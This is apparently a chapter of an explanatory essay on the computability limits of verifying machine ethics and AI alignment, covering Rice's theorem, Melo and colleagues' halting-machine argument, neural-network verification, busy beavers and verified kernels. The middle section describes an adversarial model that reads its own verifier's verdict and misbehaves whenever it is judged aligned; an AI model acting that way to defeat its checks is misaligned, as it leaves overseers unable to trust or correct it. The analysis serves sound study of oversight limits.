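The simplest moral theory for a machine is a finite list of forbidden outputs. A program can enforce it on any machine by checking each output against the list and blocking those that appear there. But no program can decide in advance, for every machine, whether it will ever produce a forbidden output. This is the earlier question about "DELETE" with a longer list, so Rice's theorem applies.

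Judging a machine by the consequences of its outputs is harder, because the verifier also has to predict the world. The onlooker who shoots the villain beside the rusted switch injures her without doing any good. The shot is wrong if judged by its actual results, but may be excusable if judged by what the onlooker had reason to expect. To judge it by actual results, a verifier needs to know about the rust, and no description of the onlooker's program will include that fact.

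If a moral theory counts all later consequences, complete knowledge of the present is still not enough to judge every output. Suppose a machine's only output is a command that starts a program T on a dam's computer, which opens the floodgates and causes a flood if and only if T halts. If the dam's computer has unlimited memory, no program can judge this command correctly for every T. So under such a theory, even a filter that examines one output at a time will sometimes fail.

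A time limit changes this, because if only the next hundred years count, a program could in principle simulate the dam's computer for that long and see whether the gates open. To judge wider effects, the program would also have to simulate the people downstream, if a program can do that at all.

### Robots that never stop

Rice's theorem is about programs that take an input and may eventually stop with an output. A robot instead repeats a cycle of sensing its surroundings, planning and acting. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021) extend Rice's theorem to robot programs in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists this extension.

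The proof of the paper's first theorem starts with a robot that always acts ethically, but would sometimes act unethically if someone replaced certain parts of its program. A new program behaves like the original and also runs 100 steps of a Turing machine T in each cycle. If T halts, the program switches to the replacement parts. A robot running this program always acts ethically if and only if T never halts. Since no program can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, no program can determine whether an arbitrary robot will always act ethically. The same proof works for obeying the law, and for any other property that a robot can lose in this way.

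Each cycle still finishes on time, so the robot never freezes as Fox's bus does. The step-counting construction needs inputs of unlimited length, whereas this one needs a robot with an unlimited lifespan and, because T may keep using more tape, unlimited memory.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann's second theorem allows for robots with limited memory. An observer has a module that examines two robots' programs and data and predicts whether the message one is about to send the other will be ethical. In one example, the second robot faces a trolley problem, and the observer considers it ethical to tell it to go left and unethical to tell it to go right. They design a robot that uses the module to predict whether a robot with the other's program would send an ethical message in its place, and then does the opposite. When the robot meets a copy of itself, the prediction is about its own message, so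 the module is wrong. Cohen's argument about virus detectors used the same trick.

This proof works even if the module is not a computer program, as long as robots can consult it. It therefore does not rule out an oracle that only the observer can use. If the robots have limited memory, the proof rules out only modules small enough for a robot to run.

Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann conclude that observers cannot rely on an "ethical governor" to verify that robots' interactions will always be ethical. This is true of a governor that has to predict each message. But a governor that reads each finished message before passing it on can block "go right" every time, because the robot cannot do the opposite of an answer the governor has not yet given.

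### When does a late lapse make a machine immoral?

The step-counting construction also works for morality. Let F run T for as many steps as the input is long. If T halts within those steps, F does something monstrous. Otherwise, F acts like a moral machine G. Whether a verifier can decide if F is moral depends on how morality is defined.

If a moral machine must never do wrong in any possible situation, F is moral exactly when T never halts. Morality is then undecidable, even with a time limit, if the other conditions of the construction hold.

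A theory could instead judge a machine only on situations that might arise within, say, a billion years. If the length of inputs and the time for each reply are also limited, it is decidable whether the machine is moral, as it was for intelligence, provided the theory gives a definite verdict on every possible record of behaviour.

A theory that adds up good and harm may give little weight to harm in very remote situations. F is then a problem only in borderline cases, as it was for Legg and Hutter's score.

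The construction may not work under moral theories based on character. A person who has resolved to commit murder if anyone finds an odd perfect number is arguably already wicked, even if no such number exists. If the same is true of machines, F is immoral whether or not T halts, so deciding whether F is moral would not decide whether T halts.

Englert and colleagues mention a real program that raises this question, the *Bundestrojaner*, spyware developed for the German authorities. Some versions contained code that would have violated the constitution if anyone had activated it. Many people would object to such code even if it never ran. But programs often contain leftover lines that cannot run on any input, and it seems odd to call such a line an intention. Under a theory in which harmful lines matter only if they can run, however, a verifier has to find out which lines can run, and Englert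 and colleagues proved that this is undecidable.

### Undecidable or just too expensive?

Some moral questions are decidable in principle but take too much time or memory to answer. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy call these intractable and separate them from undecidable ones. They put Rice's theorem and the result about robots under limits of deduction, and work by Reynolds and Brundage on "bottom-up ethics" under intractability. They attribute this intractability to the game-theoretic nature of ethics, meaning that the best action for one agent can depend on what the others do.

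A standard result in complexity theory illustrates how much computation a moral choice can take. Suppose a rescue coordinator has a list of people in danger and a list of pairs who cannot both be saved, perhaps because they need the same boat at the same time, and wants to save as many people as possible. Computer scientists call this the maximum independent set problem. It is NP-hard, which means a fast method for every case would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most experts think no such method exists.

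The problem is decidable, since a program can check every possible group of people. For 100 people there are about 10³⁰ groups, and checking them all at a billion groups a second would take about 40 trillion years. Faster methods can handle 100 people easily, but every known method's worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the length of the list.

The amount of computation a moral trait requires can affect whether the trait is trivial. Suppose that a moral machine must always save the largest possible number of people, within a time limit that is a polynomial in the length of the list. If P does not equal NP, as most experts believe, no machine can meet this standard, so the trait is trivial. A more reasonable theory would accept a good rescue plan that arrived in time, and some machines could then be moral.

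### Would agreement about morality help?

People who disagree about morality will disagree about which machines are moral. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths may want the bus to hit the cyclist, while someone who thinks it always wrong to sacrifice a bystander will not. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann allow for this by letting each observer have their own module, which represents what they consider ethical. Their theorem applies to each module separately, so it holds whether or not observers disagree.

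Even complete agreement would not remove the logical limit. Presumably everyone agrees that railway software should not send trains towards workers, but the robot guard cannot check in all cases whether the software would do so.

Fox writes that the decidability of morality depends on a more precise definition, which may require settling very old philosophical questions. The definition matters because it determines whether any machine is moral and whether a lapse in some remote situation counts. But it need not settle what the bus should do. Morality is undecidable under any definition by which G is moral, F is moral when T never halts, and F is immoral when T halts.

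## Does it help to build only machines that always halt, or only finite ones?

If the trouble comes from programs that may run forever, an obvious remedy is to build only programs that always halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They call an AI system aligned if it does what its designers intend. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but argue that alignment becomes decidable, "although not necessarily tractable", if developers build systems that are certain to halt.

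Building only machines that always halt helps in some cases but not in others. It helps when the length of inputs or the number of steps has a fixed limit, and a machine can be guaranteed to halt without having either limit.

### The judge and the adversary

Melo and colleagues define alignment with a judge function J, which takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable for that input and 0 if it isn't. They assume someone has already written J, which sets aside the problem of putting human values into a program. A model is aligned if J returns 1 for its output on every input. J must return 0 for at least one input-output pair, and every input must have at least one output for which J returns 1.

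Suppose that a verifier V always stops and correctly determines whether any model is aligned. Melo and colleagues construct an adversary M′, a model that contains V and can obtain its own code. Its instructions amount to this:

1. Run V on the code of M′.
2. If V prints "aligned", give the output that J rejects whenever the relevant input arrives.
3. If V prints "misaligned", answer every input with an output that J approves.

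M′ can carry out the third instruction by trying one output after another until J accepts one. V is wrong about M′ in both cases, just as Cohen's virus detector was wrong about the virus that called it.

The paper also gives a reduction from the halting problem and describes its result as a restatement of Rice's theorem. This description is fair because J depends only on inputs and outputs. But the background section overstates the theorem's scope by including whether an AI ever reaches a certain internal state, which is a syntactic trait in Fox's sense.

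The preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), contains the same argument with a few slips. For example, it attributes the contradiction to the "computability" of V, which the journal version corrects to "non-computability". The journal version also adds an introduction to Turing machines, a discussion of AI agents and a formula for penalising long runs. Its title makes a stronger claim than the preprint's, that machines that halt "resolve" the undecidability. Both versions conclude more modestly that decidability is "not a solution for the alignment problem" and only a good starting point.

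### Checking every input

Melo and colleagues start from an ordinary feed-forward neural network, which always halts because it has a fixed number of layers and each layer performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If every input is L bits long, there are 2^L possible inputs, so a verifier can run the network on each one, apply J to each output, and stop with the right answer.

The number of inputs is the difficulty. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens is

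100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000.

That corresponds to an L of about 16,610 bits. Melo and colleagues suggest 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit on running time. If each prompt took only one step to check, 2^80 steps would be enough to check every four-token prompt but not every five-token prompt. Running 2^80 steps would still take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

They also propose putting J between the network and its users to replace any output it rejects. The number of inputs then no longer matters, but this controls the system without revealing whether the original network was aligned.

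### A loop around a model that halts

A language model generates one token at a time. Each token takes a limited amount of computation, but the model normally continues until it produces an end-of-text token. Nothing guarantees that it ever will, so deployed systems stop it after a set number of tokens.

An AI agent adds an outer loop. A program passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser or a file system, feeds the results back to the model, and repeats this until the model signals that the task is finished. Melo and colleagues point out that the agent may run forever even if every call to the model halts.

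Even a very simple model is enough to bring back the halting problem. Suppose the outer program keeps the tape of a Turing machine T in a file. In each round, it passes T's current state and the scanned symbol to the model, which looks them up in a finite table and returns the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A verifier could quickly check every possible input to this model. But if the file can grow without limit, the agent as a whole reproduces T. If the outer program also sends a harmful command once T halts, no verifier can determine for every T whether the agent will ever send it.

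Melo and colleagues want every agent to reach a final state that no input can make it leave. A counter in the outer program could force this, or a parameter inside the model could change with each round until the model's output no longer varies. The final state may be a small loop, such as printing "Wait" forever. They suggest allowing only about 32 final states, so that human specialists can study each one.

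The journal version also proposes giving the agent a reason to stop. Its utility after time t in state s would be

U(t, s) = R(s) − αe^(βt),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching s, and the second term is a cost that grows ever faster with time. If no reward exceeds 1,000, α is 1 and β is 0.1 per hour, the cost overtakes every possible reward after about 69 hours.

This guarantees halting only if the agent actually maximises U. Melo and colleagues use "inner alignment" to mean that a model pursues the objective its designers specified, and they have just proved that whether a model does so is undecidable. A counter outside the model is therefore much safer, because it works whatever the model's objective is.

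### Does halting make alignment decidable?

A verifier that always stops must be wrong about some machine that always halts. This follows from the adversary M′ that Melo and colleagues construct, which always halts because V and J always stop and the search for an approved output always succeeds. This is a problem for their claim that ensuring halting is decidable for an AI system also ensures that other non-trivial properties, especially alignment, are decidable.

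The check of all 2^L inputs does not contradict this. It gives the right answer for every machine that always halts, but it stops only if the machine it is testing stops. If M′ contains this check in place of V, the check runs M′, which runs the check on M′, and so on forever, so M′ never halts. The check has made no mistake about a halting machine, but it gives no answer for M′, and a general verifier must always answer.

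So a verifier needs a limit that it can find in the machine's description. Suppose that every machine has a counter that stops it after a million steps and gives a default output. Each test then ends within a known number of steps, so the check of all 2^L inputs always finishes. M′ is not a problem, because its counter stops it before its copy of the verifier finishes.

Even a visible limit may not help when inputs can have any length. The programs in the step-counting construction all visibly halt, but if J rejects some output for arbitrarily long inputs, no verifier can determine which of these programs are aligned.

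A limit of a million steps for all inputs avoids this too. As with the limit of 5 steps in Gajser's work, the machine never reads past a fixed point, so if J also ignores the rest of the input, a verifier has to consider only finitely many cases. A limit of a thousand steps per input symbol would also guarantee that the machine halts, but it would leave alignment undecidable. So the counter that Melo and colleagues recommend makes alignment decidable in principle, provided that its limit is fixed in advance and does not grow with the input.

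### Languages in which every program halts

Logicians have studied this question in detail for programming languages that cannot express an endless loop. *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions* (Matos, 2016) considers the functions computable in one such language, Loop. Before a Loop program starts repeating a block of instructions, it fixes the number of repetitions, so every Loop program halts.

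This restriction excludes very little that anyone would want to run. If some program computes a function for every input within a time limit that a Loop program can calculate, a Loop program can compute that function too. Such limits include 2^n steps for an input of length n, and far larger ones.

Matos shows that no program can decide whether an arbitrary Loop program ever outputs 0. For any Turing machine T, a Loop program can take a number t, simulate t steps of T, and output 0 if T halts at step t and 1 otherwise. This program outputs 0 for some t if and only if T halts.

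The result applies to the judge function. If a model and its judge are both Loop programs, the program that runs the model and passes its output to the judge is also a Loop program. This combined program outputs 0 on exactly the inputs where the model misbehaves, so the model is aligned exactly when the combined program never outputs 0.

Matos compares many such questions for Loop programs and for arbitrary programs. In the table, "neither" means that no program can confirm every "yes" and no program can confirm every "no":

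| Question | Loop programs | Arbitrary programs |
|---|---|---|
| Does it halt on every input? | Decidable (always "yes") | Neither |
| Does it output 0 on input 0? | Decidable | A program can confirm every "yes" |
| Does it output 0 on some input? | A program can confirm every "yes" | A program can confirm every "yes" |
| Do two programs compute the same function? | A program can confirm every "no" | Neither |
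| Does every number appear as an output? | Neither | Neither |

Building only machines that always halt helps with alignment, though less than Melo and colleagues claim. On their definition, a model that fails to answer some input is not aligned. If models can be arbitrary programs, no program can correctly confirm all the aligned models, or all the misaligned ones. If models are Loop programs, which always halt, testing one input after another will expose any misaligned model in finite time, but it can never prove that a model is aligned.

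Matos also asks how much a designer must restrict the inputs to make the question about 0 decidable. Suppose a front end converts whatever a user types into one of 500 menu options before the program sees it. A verifier can then try all 500. If the front end leaves infinitely many possibilities, the step-counting construction still works, so the question is undecidable.

The second row of the table shows that Rice's theorem fails for Loop programs. Some of them output 0 on input 0 and others don't, yet a verifier can find out which a given program does by running it once. This property depends on a single output, but Hoyrup (2015) proves in *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* that some decidable properties depend on infinitely many.

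We can number all Loop programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call a function simple if, for every n, some program numbered n or lower gives the same first n outputs. Although this condition covers infinitely many outputs, a verifier that is given the function's program can decide whether it holds. If the verifier receives program 50, for example, that program itself meets the condition for every n of 50 or more. The verifier has to check only the values of n below 50, which it can do because every program on the list halts. Someone who could see the function's outputs but not its program could not decide whether the function is simple, however many outputs they looked at.

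In *The Decidable Properties of Subrecursive Functions* (2016), Hoyrup shows that every decidable or semi-decidable property of such functions can be built from two kinds of conditions, a fixed list of opening outputs and a limit like the one in this example, possibly with a different rate of growth. The result holds for any family of always-halting programs that a computer can list, including polynomial-time programs with a built-in clock. Computer scientists call the corresponding families of functions subrecursive classes. The study of how to number them goes back at least to Kozen's *Indexings of subrecursive classes* (1980).

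It is hard to think of a safety requirement that resembles simplicity in this sense. "Never outputs DELETE" is the sort of property people care about, and it remains undecidable for Loop programs.

### Finite computers

Real computers have finite memory, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it receives no further input and makes no random choices, a verifier can find out whether it halts by simulating it for 2^M steps, as with a Turing machine confined to a fixed stretch of tape.

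Melo and colleagues reply that checking any finite computer would take a much larger one, which would need a still larger one to check it. This somewhat overstates the memory needed. To check a computer with M bits of memory, the verifier needs M bits to simulate it and about M more to count up to 2^M steps. For a computer with a million bits, the counter takes an extra 125 kilobytes, plus a little working space. But the check might also take 2^1,000,000 steps, or about 10^301,030, so the obstacle is time, which a bigger computer would barely reduce.

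Exhaustive simulation is the crudest method. Better ones exist for neural networks, along with theorems about how much better they can be.

### How hard is it to verify a neural network?

Many networks are built from a simple unit called a ReLU, which is on when its input is positive and outputs that input unchanged, and is otherwise off and outputs 0. Once a verifier has fixed which units are on, the rest of the network only multiplies by constants and adds. If the safety property consists of linear conditions, such as "the speed never exceeds 30", the standard method of linear programming can quickly determine whether any input with that pattern of units breaks it. There are finitely many patterns, so a program can decide the question by checking each one, even when there are infinitely many real-number inputs.

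A network with n units has up to 2^n patterns, so one with 100 ReLUs could have about 10^30. Melo and colleagues suggest listing the regions of input space that correspond to these patterns instead of trying all 2^L inputs. This is often more tractable, but the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the size of the network.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input breaks such a property is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because a program can quickly check a proposed pattern, and it is NP-hard because ReLUs can express logical conditions. If a, b and c are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) is 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) measures how far a number x between 0 and 1 is from the nearer end, so the property can require every input to be exactly 0 or 1. A network can therefore represent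 any logical puzzle made of "at least one of these three" conditions. Finding an input that breaks the property then means solving the puzzle, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and verification tools do handle some large networks. The 2022 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition included tasks on VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But a typical task is to check whether small changes to one picture can change the network's answer, which is far narrower than checking whether the network behaves well on every picture.

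For transformers, the networks behind today's language models, the answer depends on how we idealise them. Jorge Pérez, Pablo Barceló and Javier Marinkovic proved that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if it calculates with exact fractions of unlimited length and can keep producing output forever. Questions about what such a transformer will eventually do are therefore undecidable.

Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange studied transformer encoders that process a text once and output "yes" or "no", so they always halt. They proved in 2024 that no program can decide, for every encoder of a common idealised kind, whether some text makes it output "yes". This is another case where guaranteed halting does not make the question decidable, because inputs have no maximum length. If the encoder's numbers have a fixed number of digits, as they do on real hardware, the question becomes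 decidable, but some versions of it provably take more than polynomial time.

A deployed language model has fixed precision and a maximum prompt length. If its settings also fix any random choices and limit the number of tokens it may produce, every question about its replies is decidable. Trying every prompt always works, but there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens.

### Does a verifier have to cover every finite system?

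Gumbau Mezquita argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines doesn't escape undecidability. He relies on a theorem about finite structures that the logician Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as cities and the roads that connect them. Logicians can describe these structures with sentences in first-order logic, such as "every city has a road to some other city". Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

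The proof is a reduction that turns any Turing machine T into a sentence describing a complete run of T as a grid, with tape squares along one side and steps along the other. The sentence is true of a grid if the first row is T's starting position, each later row follows from the previous one by T's rules, and T halts in some row. A finite grid like this exists exactly when T halts. The sentence's negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when T never halts, so a program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would confirm every case in which a machine runs forever.

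Gumbau Mezquita applies this to hardware. He grants that it is decidable whether a system is safe on one particular finite configuration, but not whether it is safe on all possible finite configurations.

The theorem is correct, but it does not contradict what Melo and colleagues claim about inputs of fixed length. They propose checking one network whose inputs are L bits long. This is a single finite case, which Gumbau Mezquita's concession covers. A hospital that wants to know whether its dosing software can ever recommend a lethal dose needs to check the software on its own computer, not every computer that anyone could build.

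Some people do need the wider guarantee. Suppose a company sells a program that searches for an odd perfect number until its memory runs out, and wipes the disk if it finds one. For any particular amount of memory, a verifier can determine whether the disk is safe. But to promise that the program is safe on every computer a customer might buy, the company would have to prove that there are no odd perfect numbers. The same difficulty arises with inputs of any length, since each length is a separate finite case and the guarantee has to cover them all. Gumbau Mezquita is right about such guarantees, and Trakhtenbrot's theorem leads to the same conclusion as the step-counting construction.

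He thinks advanced AI always needs the wider guarantee, because a system that modifies itself may turn into any of these configurations. This doesn't follow for a closed computer with M bits of memory. Its software is part of its memory, so however it rewrites itself, it stays within the same 2^M states, and an exhaustive check includes them all. The argument is stronger for a system that can acquire more hardware.

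Gumbau Mezquita also argues that verifying even one fixed structure can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, however long it takes. He infers that, if P does not equal PSPACE, some safety specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. But that assumption rules out only polynomial time, and there are running times between polynomial and exponential.

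His example is chess, which has a finite number of positions, about 10^44 by his figure. There is therefore a correct answer to whether White can force a win, but no one can examine every position. However, the theorem that chess is PSPACE-hard concerns how the difficulty grows with N on an N-by-N board. It does not establish how long it would take to settle the question for the ordinary board, which is a single case.

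## Does impossibility for all machines rule out proof about one machine?

The ordinary chessboard is a single case, and so is an AI system that a company is about to release. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) based its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), on this point. Many news reports had treated the theorem as proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. CSER accepts that no procedure can predict what arbitrary code will do. But engineers study particular programs, and they routinely predict some consequences of running them. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

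In the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, a co-author of the reply wrote more bluntly that this type of reasoning "proves too much" because it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program. That is a fair criticism of the headlines, but the theorem has no such implication.

Alfonseca and colleagues also assumed that a superintelligent machine can run any program. CSER answers that engineers could design an AI not to run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want to solve aren't arbitrary, so even a system that surpassed humans at every routine task would not need this ability. CSER adds that a person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program, but people have reasons for the programs they choose, and hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle.

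Fox ends with a similar point from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). If people were handed a highly intelligent machine and had to work out how to control it, Russell writes, "we would be toast", because the machine might as well have come from outer space. People are in a better position because they decide what goes into the machines they build.

This is true of programs that people write line by line. Russell makes an exception for methods of building AI that guarantee nobody will understand the result, and Fox worries that deep learning may be such a method. The developers of a language model choose its training data and procedure, but nobody individually picks the billions of numbers that result. They have full control only over the ordinary software around the model. CSER's restriction could be applied there, but a strict ban on arbitrary subroutines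 would stop coding assistants from writing and running new programs, which they do constantly. Limiting how long each program may run and which files it may access would be less disruptive.

### One program, infinitely many questions

Studying a particular program is not enough to avoid undecidability. For a fixed program R, "Does R do harm on this input?" is a single question, so it is trivially decidable. The same is true of "Is there any input on which R does harm?", even though R may accept infinitely many inputs. The difficulty arises when a checker must determine, for any input D, whether R does harm on D, because it then has infinitely many answers to get right.

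No program can predict, for every input, whether a universal machine will halt. A universal machine has only one rule table, but it halts exactly when the machine described in its input halts, so such a program would decide the halting problem.

The proof of Theorem 1 works in the same way. HaltHarm is a single fixed program that takes T and I as input, and it is impossible to predict in general only because it runs whatever it receives. CSER's distinction between particular and arbitrary programs therefore doesn't answer the theorem without the restriction on subroutines.

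The difference matters for an assistant that runs code its customers send, for example. Before release, the developer can ask whether any customer's code could make the assistant wipe the company's disk. One proof might settle that single question for all customers. It is harder to build a monitor that predicts what each customer's code will do before it runs, and without a limit on running time, no program can do this correctly for all code.

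The developer's single question is trivially decidable, but that doesn't reveal the answer. For that, the developer needs a proof.

### The five-state machines

The busy beaver problem shows that proofs about individual machines can be hard to find. To illustrate how hard containment would be, Alfonseca and colleagues noted in 2021 that about 40 machines with five states seemed to run forever, though nobody had proved it. They argued that judging a superintelligent machine should be harder than judging these tiny ones. Allen Brady, who had solved the four-state problem, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the five-state answer.

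S(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state, two-symbol Turing machine takes on a blank tape before halting. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. In 2024, an online collaboration called bbchallenge proved that this number is S(5) by showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

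There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, but only 181,385,789 remained after the collaborators removed redundant ones. Simulation was enough to settle the ones that halt. For the rest, the collaborators wrote programs called deciders, each of which can prove that certain kinds of machine run forever. No decider can handle every Turing machine, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

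A configuration is a machine's state, its head position and everything on its tape. Almost all the deciders try to prove that a machine never halts by finding a set of configurations that contains the starting one, contains no halting one, and has no step leading out of it.

For example, suppose that whenever a machine in state A reads a blank, it writes a 1, moves right and stays in state A. Let the set contain every configuration in which the machine is in state A with only blanks under its head and to the right. The machine starts in this set on a blank tape, and each step leads to another configuration in the set, so it never halts. Engineers who verify software use the same method and call such a set an invariant.

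No decider worked on thirteen machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into an endless loop. The proof for another, Skelet #17, takes almost 7,000 lines.

Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for 47,176,870 steps. If it is still running after that, it will never halt. This test was also correct in 2021, but nobody could prove it then.

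The result weakens Alfonseca and colleagues' illustration, because people settled all of those machines within about three years. It also casts some doubt on CSER's claim that writing a program whose outcome is "unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort". People did eventually predict Skelet #1, but it was extremely hard to predict, even though it came from a list of all the small machines and nobody had designed it to be difficult. Training also finds neural networks by search, so experience with handwritten code may be a poor guide to how predictable they are.

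Six-state machines are harder to settle. The July edition of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin for busy beaver researchers, reported 1,064 unsettled ones, counting equivalent machines as one. The September edition reported that the number had fallen to 797 by the end of that month, partly because people were using AI more.

The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности* (2026) that an AI system from Google DeepMind and the University of Cambridge had discovered and proved exact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines. Each rule covers many steps at once. The rules resemble the one in the Collatz conjecture, which holds that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. Nobody yet knows whether the 11 machines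 halt. It is therefore possible to know exactly how a machine works without knowing what it will eventually do.

### A machine that set theory cannot settle

For some individual machines, the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough to prove whether the machine halts. These are the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. bbchallenge's *Advanced topics on Busy Beavers* gives a short argument for this limit, assuming that ZF proves only true statements about machines.

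1. Let M be a machine that lists the theorems of ZF one by one and halts if it finds the theorem "M never halts". M can refer to itself because a program can obtain its own description.
2. If M halted, ZF would have proved a false statement. So M never halts.
3. Since M never halts, it never finds the theorem. So "M never halts" is true, but ZF does not prove it.

Yedidia and Aaronson constructed the first explicit Turing machine of this kind, with 7,910 states, in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). The smallest one now known has 215 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which credits it to Vladimir Reshetnikov and dates it to 21 October 2026. The record was 432 states until that month, when people working with ChatGPT and Claude helped reduce it several times. The wiki is written by volunteers and is not the strongest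 source, but it links to a formal proof that anyone can check by computer.

The 215-state machine goes through all possible proofs in ZF and halts if it finds one of 0 = 1. It runs forever if ZF is consistent, meaning free of contradictions. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, ZF cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so it cannot then prove that this machine runs forever.

A programmer could make the machine call HarmHumans() if it ever halts. Nearly all mathematicians believe that ZF is consistent, so they would expect the resulting program to be harmless, but nobody could prove this from the axioms of ZF. A stronger set of axioms can prove it, but there will then be another program that those axioms cannot settle. If a program does reach the call, however, a record of its run proves that it does.

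A small program can still be hard to verify. ZF can settle every five-state machine, and the smallest machine it cannot settle has between 6 and 215 states. Scott Aaronson once conjectured that ZF already fails at 20 states. After new discoveries about six-state machines, he wrote in *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he ought to lower his estimate.

A developer who can choose the program can often avoid these cases. Suppose a program P never outputs "DELETE", but nobody can prove it. The developer can add a filter that replaces "DELETE" with "BLOCKED", and can then easily prove that the filtered program never outputs "DELETE". Because P never outputs it either, the two programs compute the same function. A developer who insists on a proof therefore has to give up some ways of writing the program, but can still get any safe input-output behaviour. This supports Russell's point, at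 least for faults that a filter can recognise in an output.

### Finding a proof and checking it

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To check it, a program goes down the list and confirms that each statement is one or the other. The check always finishes and requires no insight.

Finding a proof can be much harder. A program can try every possible text in order of length, but with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^1,699 texts of 1,000 symbols. If the statement has no proof, the search never ends.

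No program can calculate in advance how long the search for a proof must go on. Suppose one could compute, for any statement, a length such that if the statement has a proof, it has one no longer than that. To learn whether machine T halts on input I, we could run the program on the statement "T halts on I" and check every text up to the length it gave. If T halts, the record of its run can be turned into a proof, so we would find one. If we found none, T would run forever. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such program exists.

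Because checking a proof is different from finding it, people can rely on a proof without trusting whoever found it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* gives an example. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had accepted every step.

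Readers had to take more on trust in Brady's proof for four-state machines, published in 1983. He examined the last difficult cases on long printouts and reported that it "was determined to the author's satisfaction" that none would ever stop. The bbchallenge collaborators confirmed his answer with Coq, the proof checker they also used for five-state machines.

A proof checker can have bugs, so it helps to check a proof with a second one. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the five-state proof from Coq into Lean, and the proofs for the last two machines followed within two weeks. But even two perfect checkers can't confirm that the theorem is the one people wanted. Someone has to read the statement and decide what it means, which is much easier for a claim about Turing machines than for a claim that an AI is safe.

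### A verified operating system kernel

CSER mentions an operating system among the successes of formal verification. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) that its C code does what a precise specification requires. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes and finishes every request.

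The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code. The project took roughly 20 person-years. About 11 went into the proof and most of the rest into reusable tools. Verifying the code also exposed 144 defects that testing had missed.

The 2009 proof assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly language were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. The hardware assumption matters because a proof about what the kernel computes does not exclude leaks through timing, which Lampson worried about in 1973. In 2018 researchers published Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets from small timing differences that arise when a processor predicts which instructions come next.

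Alfonseca and colleagues argue that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, and is unusable for superintelligence. One of their reasons is that a superintelligent machine would be written in a Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express any program. This is a weak reason, because the formally verified seL4 kernel is written in C, which is Turing-complete apart from limits on memory. The kernel also lets users run whatever programs they like, and it restricts what those programs can reach without predicting what they will do.

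Their other reason is that a superintelligence takes the state of the world as its input. This is harder to answer.

### Building an AI together with its proof

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) that people run powerful AI only with a proof that it meets their safety requirements. An AI could do the difficult work of writing the program and finding the proof, and a simple checker that people trust could then check the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro also want hardware that runs only programs with a valid proof. For neural networks, they hope to extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that is easier to verify.

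David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell and Tegmark, set out a more general plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). The plan has three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

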